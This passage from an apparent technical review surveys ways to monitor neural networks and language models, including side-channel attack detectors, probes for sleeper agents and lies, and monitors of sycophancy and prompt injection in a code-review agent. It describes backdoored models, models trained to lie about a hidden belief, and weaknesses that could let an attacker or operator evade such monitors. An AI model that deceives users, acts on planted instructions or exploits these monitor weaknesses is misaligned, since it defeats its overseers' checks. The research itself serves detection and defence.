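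A false positive rate of 10 per cent is too high for most uses, because nearly all the alarms would be false if adversarial images were rare. The monitor also took 169 milliseconds to reach a decision after LeNet-5 had finished, although the researchers expect processing the segments in parallel to shorten this.

Larger networks are harder to monitor this way. For a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, the recordings were so much longer that the researchers reduced the sampling rate to 1 billion samples per second. Guesses from single segments were then right only 27 to 49 per cent of the time. In the clothing test, reducing the rate from 2 billion to 1 billion had cut the first segment's accuracy from 65 to 32 per cent. Photographs are also harder to classify than clothing, so the lower sampling rate may only partly explain the low accuracy on CIFAR-10. The monitor still detected nearly all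 the adversarial photographs at its best threshold, with some false alarms.

### Power on a microcontroller

Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, got much better results with a simpler method on much smaller chips. They put a 10-ohm resistor in a microcontroller's power supply line and measured the voltage across it, which rises and falls with the current. They tested three small networks, for digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and spoken keywords, on two models of microcontroller.

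Before the monitor goes into use, the developer records about 100 power traces of normal inputs for each class. One becomes the template, and the developer calculates how strongly each of the others correlates with it. At run time, the monitor correlates the new trace with the template for the predicted class. If r is this correlation, and the normal correlations have average m and standard deviation s, the deviation is

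z = (r - m) / s

With m = 0.98, s = 0.004 and r = 0.95, for example, z is -7.5. The monitor raises an alarm when r is more than about 4.6 standard deviations from m, which should happen less than once in 100,000 times with normal inputs.

The paper describes this as a one-sample t-test, whose usual formula divides s by the square root of the number of traces. Taken literally, that formula would make the monitor flag about 64 per cent of normal inputs, because single traces vary much more than averages of 100 traces. The reported results make sense only if the monitor compares each new trace with the spread of single traces, as above.

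In 318,400 tests, the monitor missed 40 adversarial inputs and raised no false alarms. The published detection rate implies that about 250,000 of the inputs were adversarial and 68,000 normal. With no false alarms on the normal inputs, the true false-alarm rate under these conditions is probably below 1 in 20,000. One likely reason for the better results is that a microcontroller does few operations at a time, while the FPGA can do up to 1,600 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, which makes the contribution of any single value harder to distinguish.

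Noise still made single raw traces of a normal and an adversarial image look almost the same. Averaging 150 traces of each kind revealed a difference, but an attacker may send an altered image only once. Paul and Zuzak solved this by keeping only a very narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where the chip's activity produced a steady signal. This works with their external converter, which takes 105 million samples per second. The converter on one of the microcontrollers takes only 5.14 million, so the same signal would show up at a false frequency of about 0.55 MHz, and the filter would need a different setting.

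The monitor uses only the part of the trace from the network's last layer, where adversarial inputs differed most from normal ones. In the experiments, trigger signals marked where that part began and ended. A customer with a sealed program could not add such signals and would have to find the part by matching patterns in the trace. Holding back each answer until the check finishes would also raise the time per input from about 1 millisecond to 2.6.

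The researchers also tested an attacker who knows the alarm threshold and weakens the alteration until the alarm stops. In all 500 runs, the network classified the image correctly by the time the alarm stopped. But this attacker changed only the strength of the alteration. A more capable one would search for an image that both fools the network and produces a normal-looking trace, much as Gan's team did with activations. Ding and colleagues argue that such an attack would be extremely hard because emissions depend on the computation in a complicated way, but they did not test it.

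### Telemetry from GPUs

GPUs report their own power draw, clock speeds and temperature, so a monitor needs no extra sensor. Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2021), in *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring*, tested whether these readings reveal adversarial images. They ran 12 image classifiers on one workstation, used 14 kinds of attack, and trained a detector on readings from normal and adversarial runs.

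Half of the readings came from adversarial runs, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The detector's accuracy ranged from over 90 per cent to under 60, depending on the network, the images and the attack. With all the attacks mixed, its best result was 81 per cent on digits and about 67 per cent on CIFAR-10. Power draw was the most informative measurement.

Even these figures are for an easier task than checking single images. Each run contained 15 seconds of either normal or adversarial images, so the detector only had to recognise a steady stream of one kind. The GPU warmed up from about 30 to over 60 degrees, so the researchers alternated the two kinds of run to keep the detector from using temperature as a clue. But they shuffled the individual readings before dividing them into training and test data, so two readings taken milliseconds apart could end up one in each set,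 which may have inflated the accuracy. The detector also recognised failed attacks about as well as successful ones, so it was probably responding to the changes in the images.

Power draw seems better suited to simpler questions, such as whether a data centre is training a model or serving one. Training repeats a cycle in which the GPUs process a batch of data, exchange gradients and update the weights, so power should rise and fall regularly. When GPUs serve a model, their power depends more on when users send requests. A reading every 30 milliseconds is frequent enough to show a cycle that lasts a second or more. But other repetitive jobs also produce regular power cycles, and an operator could disguise training by running other work in the gaps. The power cycle would also not show what the model was learning.

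Researchers have also begun to study electromagnetic emissions from hardware running language models. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes how an eavesdropper can use electromagnetic traces from a small device running a language model to learn about the model's text. *ClawGuard* (2026) proposes using electromagnetic signals to detect, from outside the machine, when someone has hijacked an AI agent's work.

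### Shared machines and changing hardware

The detection experiments above ran one network at a time on a dedicated device, but a serving engine batches requests, so the GPU's power reading covers many users at once. If one request in a batch of 64 is malicious, its effect on the reading is mixed with that of the other 63. Per-process performance counters do not separate the requests either, because the engine handles them all in the same process.

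Performance counters also depend on the software of the machine they monitor. Perf needs administrator rights for this kind of measurement, so anyone who controls the operating system can disable it or falsify its results. An antenna or a resistor with its own recorder avoids this problem, but someone has to install it next to the chip. Ding and colleagues therefore exclude cloud services from their method.

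A power template works only for the device and model it came from. Paul and Zuzak say developers must record new templates after a hardware change or a substantial model update, and should do so periodically as the chip ages. Their monitor can't distinguish an attack from a hardware fault or ageing, since each can make the power trace unusual.

Darvishi (2026), in *From Sensors to Silicon*, proposes a design for small devices that tries to identify why a network's confidence has dropped. The cause could be a failing sensor, an unfamiliar input, malicious software, a chip fault or overheating, and each calls for a different response. The design estimates the most likely cause from the network's confidence, performance counters, temperature, power and checks on the sensors, then chooses a response, such as switching to another sensor or resetting the chip. Darvishi describes a prototype on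 a chip that includes an FPGA and lists the error rates and delays the prototype is meant to measure, but the paper's abstract gives no results.

### Faults in the detector itself

A detector in hardware can also break. In *Silent Blindness* (2026), Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues simulated faults in malware detectors that use performance counters. These detectors don't monitor neural networks, but many use the same kinds of classifier.

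A decision tree that reads four performance counters normally detected 97.0 per cent of malware, but the worst single fault reduced this to 36.9 per cent. About half of the possible faults changed the detection and false alarm rates by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an operator who watched only those rates would not notice them. In a detector based on a weighted sum, a single flipped bit reduced the detection rate to zero. About 14 per cent of faults in detectors based on weighted sums or small neural networks lowered the detection rate by at least five percentage points, compared with 5 to 6 per cent in trees. A linear probe in hardware would probably have the same weakness, because it also depends on a few stored weights.

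Redundancy made the detectors much more resistant to faults. When ten detectors voted with equal weight, no simulated fault lowered detection by as much as five points in any of the 13 four-counter designs. For the decision tree, protecting 16 of its 115 parts would reduce the worst loss from 60.1 points to 3.3 if the protection worked perfectly. The researchers have not yet checked these results on physical chips.

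When a detector raises no alarms, there may have been no attacks, or it may have stopped detecting them. Operators can tell which by regularly running an input that should set off the alarm.

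## What probes have detected that the text does not show

A lie detector for language models is harder to test than a malware detector, which can be run on known malware, because it is difficult to be sure that any particular answer is a lie. Suppose a model responds to a question about dangerous viruses with "I do not know the answer." That is a lie only if the model knows the answer. The words are the same either way, so a text monitor has little evidence to distinguish the two cases, but the activations might differ.

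Requests for harmful help are usually visible in the text, so people can label training examples by reading them. Researchers have to label lies and mistakes the model is about to make some other way, and the method they choose largely determines what the probe learns.

### Planted triggers

Anthropic reported an early success in 2024 in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. The sleeper agents were language models it had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. The researchers had chosen the triggers themselves, so they could label every prompt correctly.

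The probes needed no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The researchers built them from generic pairs of texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. A simple way to turn such pairs into a probe is to subtract one average activation from the other:

w = (average with "yes") - (average with "no")

If the averages are (3, 4) and (1, 4), w is (2, 0). Whatever the two averages share cancels out, so the second number does not affect this probe's output.

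The probes had AUROCs above 0.99, and the approach worked across several models, triggers and training methods. Anthropic attributes this to how prominently the models' activations record whether a prompt will set off the bad behaviour. But that prominence may result from how the company made the models. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ask whether such a model is deceiving anyone or has only acquired a conditioned reflex. They say a detector for one might not work on the other.

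### Instructed lies

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers at Apollo Research trained a probe to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reuses their training method. In each pair of training examples, the model's answer is the same unfinished true statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, describes the model as honest in one example and deceptive in the other. The statement stops before the model could complete it truthfully or falsely, so the model never lies in these examples, and the labels record whether the prompt described it as honest or deceptive.

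Goldowsky-Dill's group reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the published code set the threshold differently from the method described. The method averages the token scores in each ordinary answer and sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of those averages exceed it. The code pooled the tokens of all the answers and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of the individual token scores exceeded it, which gives long answers more influence. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive answers.

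*Probing and Steering* trained the same kind of probe on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, along with probes for high-stakes conversations, where a bad answer could do serious damage, and for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. The table shows the best AUROC among five probe designs.

| Behaviour | Held-out part of the training set | New dataset | AUROC on the new dataset |
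|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | AI Liar, 54 examples | 0.992 |
| Deception | 1.000 | Roleplaying, 742 examples | 0.706 |
| High stakes | 0.996 | real conversations | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | arithmetic | 0.879 |

The study tests whether each probe works on new data for its own behaviour, not whether a deception probe can also detect sycophancy. The two deception results probably differ so much because AI Liar resembles the training data. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the system prompt makes one deceptive, whereas in Roleplaying the answers themselves differ. A probe could therefore do well on AI Liar by picking up the system prompt's effect on later tokens, without detecting deception. Goldowsky-Dill's probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with the 70-billion-parameter model, so model size may matter too.

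The sycophancy result is weaker than it looks. In the arithmetic test, a supposed professor might claim that 14 × 19 is 269, and the model either agrees or corrects the mistake. In the training data, 29 per cent of the non-sycophantic examples are honest agreements with a true claim. If the arithmetic set has the same share, a probe that detected only agreement would have an AUROC of

0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.855

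The best probe scored only slightly higher, at 0.879, and a reader can see agreement in the text without a probe. The study states that it did not check whether its probes can tell sycophantic from honest agreement.

*Rift* (2026) reports a similar problem with a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After training on lies about geography, the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, and the paper concedes that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

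Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute 70.6 per cent of the variation in such probes' performance to the choice of instructions in the prompt. Their best universal probe raised the AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, but they chose after seeing the results, so this figure is an upper limit. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance could come close to it. They therefore advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and train a probe for each.

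### Is it really a lie?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main obstacle is a lack of examples that anyone can confidently label as deception. Some deceptive behaviour involves no plan. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything, and a dog that whines to get into the garden may simply have learned that whining works. A poker player, however, bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Developers worry most about this last kind of deception in models, but a single transcript rarely shows which kind it contains. To find out, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour depends on what the other party believes.

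Role-play makes it harder to label a response as a lie. In one scenario from MASK, a public test of honesty, the model plays a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied there had been one, but it also described its ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher. A model that treats the scenario as fiction may not be lying, just as an actor isn't lying when speaking a false line on stage.

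A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They conclude that the prompt probably changed its belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest answer. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity.

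Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can use that text to label behaviour as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models. But researchers who do this will label any deception the model doesn't write down as honest, and a probe trained on those labels may learn to detect only written plans to deceive.

### Models trained to lie

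Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B in an attempt to make models that lie while clearly believing something else. One treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. It uses the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that the user is female and then answers that it has no information.

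The researchers kept a lying example only if the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the gender models acted on the belief in situations unlike those in training. The Qwen 3.5 models did so in 60 per cent of cases and the Qwen 3.6 models in 78 per cent. The researchers found little evidence of real beliefs in most of the lying models that others had built earlier, so results on those models, good or bad, are hard to interpret.

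The researchers compared four detectors. The first is Goldowsky-Dill's probe. The second, Did-You-Lie, reads the model's activation at "yes" or "no" when it answers whether it lied in its last message. The third uses only the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" in response to 50 unrelated questions. The fourth is a language model that reads the whole exchange, including the reasoning. The table gives median results for the first three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

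| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes rank the trained liars' answers equally well, so the difference in their balanced accuracy comes from the threshold. The researchers set all three detectors in the table to flag 1 per cent of answers to ordinary instructions, and the resulting threshold for Goldowsky-Dill's probe was clearly wrong for the new questions. Ranking also got worse, so a better threshold would solve only part of the problem.

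The researchers then used a system prompt, with no training, to make ordinary models hide the user's gender. Did-You-Lie still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that its earlier weakness came from training the model to lie. Goldowsky-Dill's probe was close to chance even without that training, so it seems unsuited to this kind of lie.

The language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars. But the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage. Any test of this kind has a similar bias, because researchers can't prove that a model holds a hidden belief unless they already have some way of detecting it. The lies that are hardest to detect are therefore never included.

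Lies may be easier to detect in larger models. Across 31 models instructed to lie, all four detectors generally did better on the more capable ones, but nobody has shown the same for models trained to lie.

### Truth

A monitor could look for statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of what it intends. Such statements are much easier to collect than examples of strategic deception. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict from activations whether a statement is true. According to *Probing and Steering*, Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes fail even on simple negation. A probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" might learn only whether the city and the country belong together. It would then give a high truth score to "Paris is not in France."

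*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four, but they missed sycophantic lies and what the paper calls "expectation-inverted" lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the other types, which means it usually ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones. Training on all the types together gave good results on every one. A general truth probe is therefore possible for these datasets, but finding it took examples of each kind of lie, and developers can't supply examples of kinds nobody has thought of.

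A truth probe and a lie detector should give different results when a model makes an honest mistake. If a model invents a reference and believes it is real, the statement is false but not a lie. A probe for invented facts therefore needs labels from outside sources, such as a library catalogue, and a lie detector needs evidence of what the model believes.

### Lies and honest answers in the same words

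*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied the sentence "I do not know the answer." Its test data come from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers. The collection includes cases where a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question it has shown it can answer, and others where the same claim is honest.

The first probes tried were based on role-play. The model plays honest and deceptive characters, and the probe is the difference between its average activations in the two roles. One such probe, built from characters who hide or admit what they know, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on Llama 3.3 70B. It flagged 88 per cent of the lies, but also 95 per cent of the honest claims not to know. The probe had learned to recognise the wording of such claims, and it scored well only because 1,865 of the 2,000 honest answers did not contain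 one.

The researchers then built a probe for knowledge. They had an AI assistant, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They followed every question with the same denial, inserted as the model's answer. The probe is the difference between the average activations for the two sets, so the wording of the answer can't affect it.

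They also scored the answers with 1,000 random sets of weights to see what chance could produce. The table gives AUROCs for answers with the same wording, except for Gemma, whose answers share only an opening sentence. About 2.5 per cent of the random sets scored above the figure in the last column.

| Model | Best main role-play probe | Knowledge probe | Upper limit for random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
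| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge probe clearly beat probes with random weights on two models and narrowly beat them on a third. The Gemma result rests on only 34 lies. Probes with random weights can reach 0.73 because the lies and the honest answers follow different questions, and almost any probe picks up some of that difference. The knowledge probe may pick it up too. A simple text classifier could tell the knowledge probe's two sets of training questions apart 95 per cent of the time. On Llama, an ordinary probe trained on instructed lies did about as well as the knowledge probe on these answers, scoring 0.779.

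None of these probes is close to being a dependable monitor. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors across several kinds of lie, with thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of the honest answers in each dataset. On average, no detector caught more than 47 per cent of the lies on any model.

### Coming errors

Labels for mistakes are far easier to get, because researchers can let the model answer and check the result. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a maths or programming problem. Each probe reads the model's internal state at one of the last tokens of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

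The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that can reason briefly or at length, to generate five answers to each maths problem. Each problem's label recorded whether the most common answer was right. The last three columns give AUROCs.

| Reasoning | Problems solved (%) | Linear probe | Small neural network | Words of the question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 86.6 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
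| Medium | 91.4 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Long | 92.0 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe's predictions get worse as the model's reasoning gets longer. One plausible reason is that the probe reads the model's internal state before reasoning starts, and long reasoning gives the model more chances to recover from a bad start or go wrong. In a separate test on about 3,000 competition problems, the rank correlation between the linear probe's prediction and the model's success rate also fell, from 0.58 with short reasoning to 0.40 with long reasoning.

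Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude from the neural network's 0.76 that the information is still present but no longer linear. The evidence for this is weak. The AUROCs are averages over three sets of problems, one of which, the AIME 2025 contest, has only 30. With long reasoning, the model solved all but two of these. If the three sets count equally, moving one of those two failures from the top of the probe's ranking to the bottom would change the average by about 0.17, which is more than the gap between 0.64 and 0.76. The neural network also did much worse than the linear probe on the competition problems, with a correlation of only 0.11.

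Probes also show that a model's internal representation of difficulty partly reflects what humans find hard. Linear probes on GPT-OSS predicted how hard students had found a problem, with a correlation of 0.83 or 0.84 at every reasoning level. With more reasoning, the model solved many problems that students find hard, so difficulty for students became a poorer predictor of the model's failures. A probe trained on the model's own results predicted them better than difficulty for students did.

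Such a probe can save money even when it is only moderately accurate. A service with several models can choose the one with the highest value of

p - λ × c

where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the model's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.2, a small model has p = 0.9 and c = 0.1, and a large one has p = 0.95 and c = 1. The values are 0.88 and 0.75, so the small model gets the question. If the small model's chance were only 0.3, the large model would get it. On MATH, a standard set of problems, this rule matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS with long reasoning at about 70 per cent lower cost. A wrong prediction here only wastes some money or gives a worse answer. The researchers did not test whether a probe trained on maths works on programming.

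### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. A text monitor can often find the instructions, but the text may not show whether they changed what the model did.

Oldfield and colleagues, whose adapter-based monitor was described in an earlier section, tested this with a simple agent that decides whether to accept a proposed change to a program. In some runs, notes attached to the change included an instruction to accept it. The researchers ran each case with and without this injected instruction and kept the cases where the agent accepted the change with the instruction present. They labeled a case positive if the agent rejected the same change without the instruction. They used the same method for sycophancy, where the added text was a hint about the answer the user wanted.

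Oldfield and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models for this kind of question, compared with 0.64 to 0.80 when they asked the model without training the monitor. But a much simpler measure, how much more likely the model was to give its chosen answer than the alternative, scored 0.92 to 0.96. If "accept" was only slightly more likely than "reject", the model could easily have chosen "reject" without the injection, so much of what the monitor detects may be how close the two answers were. The tests also allowed only two answers and no written reasoning, whereas a real agent takes many steps, any of which an injection could affect.

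### Putting activations into words

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. Researchers have therefore tried to train language models to describe activations. An activation oracle receives activations from another model and answers questions about them in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder is trained to turn an activation into a written description and then rebuild the activation from the description alone. An investigator could use either one to look for something no probe was trained to detect, such as an unexpected goal.

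A language model that describes an activation can produce a fluent explanation whether or not the activation supports it. If the activation shows that a conversation is about a bank, the model may add a plausible story about fraud. Rebuilding the activation accurately from the explanation shows that the explanation as a whole carries enough information, but a sentence in it could still be false. Cooney and colleagues note that it is hard in practice to get reliable and general evidence about beliefs from such methods.

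An explanation of an activation can also be correct without being based on it. Oldfield and colleagues cite work in which a language model answered simple factual questions about a prompt roughly as well from the text as from activations. A better test is to ask about something absent from the text, such as whether Oldfield and colleagues had added a random vector to the residual stream or subtracted it. Even then, an oracle's ability to tell which they did is only weak evidence that it can describe a goal.

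Another method is to ask the suspect model to judge its own transcript. The winner of one track in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition, scored these judgements. Al Zami and colleagues calculate that their combination of role-play and knowledge probes would have come 16th of 30 on the eight datasets they could read, and that an ordinary probe trained on instructed lies would have come fifth. Questioning the model takes more computation than a probe's weighted sum, so it would suit the second stage of a cascade.

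## How much better internal readings are than reading the text

Developers have two reasons for reading activations. One is that activations contain information the text lacks, so a probe could detect things no text monitor could. The other is that a probe finds roughly what a good text monitor would find, with far less computation. If only the second reason holds, a developer with enough computing power to run a strong text monitor has little need for a probe.

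The first reason needs qualifying, because activations can't contain more information about the input than the input itself. But they can add information about the model, such as whether it has learned an answer or how close it came to giving a different one. A text monitor has to infer this from the text, though training it on many examples of the model's behavior can help.

### Harm that is visible in the text

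The probes for high-stakes conversations, mentioned earlier, are a clear example of the second reason. McKenzie and colleagues judge the stakes by what the text indicates, so a probe could at best equal a perfect reader of the text. They trained their probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on real ones. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, with about a millionth of the computation.

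The earlier calculation for probes and text monitors gives a similar figure. The probes run on Llama 3.3 70B's activations. The model's residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token, so a linear probe on one layer uses 16,384 operations per token. A text monitor with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion operations per token, roughly 980,000 times as many.

Probes save computation only if the probed model is already running to answer users, as McKenzie and colleagues assume. If a company had to run Llama 3.3 70B just to get the activations, it would need about 140 billion operations per token, almost nine times as many as the 8-billion-parameter text monitor needs. A company that buys answers from another firm's model usually can't read that model's activations at all. For such a company, a text monitor is simpler and takes less computation.

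### Replaying the same conversation

Oldfield and colleagues tested the first reason by comparing monitors that read the model's activations from its original run with monitors that read its activations as it processed an altered copy of the conversation. If the original activations contain information that the copy's activations lack, the monitors that read the copy should do worse.

The experiments used the adapter-based monitors and the two tasks described earlier, sycophancy and code review. In the sycophancy task, someone shares a story from an online forum, asks whether its author was in the wrong, and adds an opinion. The monitor predicts whether the model would have answered differently without that opinion or, in code review, without the injected instruction.

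For each model, the researchers trained one monitor on the original runs and three on altered copies:

- In the paraphrased copy, a small OpenAI model had rewritten the forum post in different words. For code review, the researchers reworded the instructions and changed the format of the tool's output, but kept the code.
- In the reformatted copy, the text was the same word for word, but all of it sat inside a single user message, with tags to show who had written what.
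- In the third copy, the whole conversation was intact, but a new system prompt told the model that it was seeing a replay.

All four monitors had to predict what had happened in the original run, and the training settings were identical.

The researchers also tried two methods that needed no training. The first was to ask the model the monitoring question directly. The second used the probabilities the model gave to its two possible answers in the original run:

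score = ln(probability of the other answer) - ln(probability of the answer given)

The score is near zero when the model gives the two answers similar probabilities. If it gave its own answer a probability of 0.55 and the other one 0.45, the score is -0.2. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the score is -4.6.

The table gives average AUROCs over five runs with different seeds and different divisions of the data.

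| Method | Sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | Sycophancy, Qwen3-32B | Sycophancy, Gemma 4 12B | Sycophancy, Gemma 4 31B | Code review, Qwen3-14B | Code review, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Monitor, paraphrased copy | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Monitor, reformatted copy | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
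| Monitor, new system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Monitor, original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Code review has results for only two models because the larger ones either accepted almost every change or rejected almost every one.

The monitor that read the original run scored only slightly higher than the three that read copies, though it did so in every column. Its largest gain over the best of the three was 0.0136 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0085 to 0.0186), for Qwen3-32B on sycophancy. For Gemma 4 12B on sycophancy, the gain was 0.0044, and the interval includes zero.

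A gain of 0.0136 means the monitor ranks between one and two more pairs correctly out of every hundred, but the monitors were already close to perfect on this task, so this removes roughly a third of the remaining ranking errors. F1, which combines the share of positive cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On code review, F1 improved by 0.01 at most.

Answer probabilities did well on sycophancy, but their performance varied much more on code review. They were barely better than guessing for Qwen3-14B, but scored slightly higher than the monitor that read the original run for Gemma 4 12B. Oldfield and colleagues suspect that this monitor had too little training data, since Gemma accepted few changes, which left less than half as many examples as in any other setting. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

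### Close calls

The paraphrased copies caused the largest losses on sycophancy, between 0.067 and 0.102, but this is weak evidence for the value of the original activations. In 13 to 17 per cent of the sycophancy test cases, paraphrasing changed the correct label because the user's opinion changed the model's answer under only one of the two wordings. A monitor that receives only the paraphrase lacks the original wording as well as the original activations.

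The researchers then tested the monitors on these cases alone, this time with the original wording. All the methods did worse on them than on the rest. The AUROC for answer probabilities fell by as much as 0.275. The monitor trained on original runs had the highest average for all four models, often with a larger lead than on the full test set. The model's answer was probably finely balanced in these cases, so that small details of its computation mattered. Each test set had only about 130 to 170 such cases per model, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

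The monitor trained on original runs also did best when the model had not yet seen the user's opinion. In this test, which used only Qwen3-14B, the model answered the plain question, and the monitor predicted whether a given opinion would have changed the answer. The monitor's advantage can't come only from traces the opinion leaves in the activations, because the run it read contained no opinion.

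### What the replays leave open

The experiment measures the advantage of the original run over a second reading by the same model, Qwen3-14B. It doesn't test a text monitor, because Qwen3-14B's activations on the three altered copies still reflect how it reacts to the text. The advantage over a different model that reads only the text could be much larger, or it could be zero.

The two-answer format and the lack of written reasoning also limit this comparison. An agent that writes a program over several hours has no obvious equivalent of the answer probabilities. If the model wrote out its reasoning, it might write that it was going along with the user, and a text monitor could read that. Oldfield and colleagues do not claim to know why the original run helps.

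### Predicting a model from its transcript

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, made the comparison with text alone. They collected surprising behaviour from real conversations and tested what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 attempts. It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names were the main cause.

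The researchers used thousands of such experiments to produce statements known to be true or false, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs". They labelled a statement true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by at most 15, and left out the cases in between. A strong language model then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each statement was true. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives AUROCs for 1,294 statements.

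| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the three readers, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. Changing the number of tool calls made no real difference, and the tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B.

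The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a link between them. Among 479 true cases, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only three. In one case, Gemma requested the goals of a Twitch channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from another tool's default setting. The descriptions of its activations were about famous streamers, which led Opus to conclude that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, Opus had noticed that the name appeared only in the default, and had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

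*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), the paper on simple factual questions from the previous section, raises a similar doubt. An activation may encode the prompt so well that a describer can in effect reconstruct the text and answer from it.

These results concern general-purpose describers, which had not been trained on the specific question being asked. Oldfield's team trained each adapter on thousands of labelled examples of a single question, so their success doesn't contradict the describers' failure. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack the causal information or whether current tools fail to extract it.

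Their second experiment comes closer to filling the gap in the replay design. They trained Qwen3-8B on 23,944 examples of how edits changed its own behaviour, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same examples about Qwen, and then reversed the roles. A model predicting its own behaviour can draw on how it processes the text, while the other model has only the transcript and what it has learned about the first model's behaviour. In both directions, the other model did just as well as the model predicting itself.

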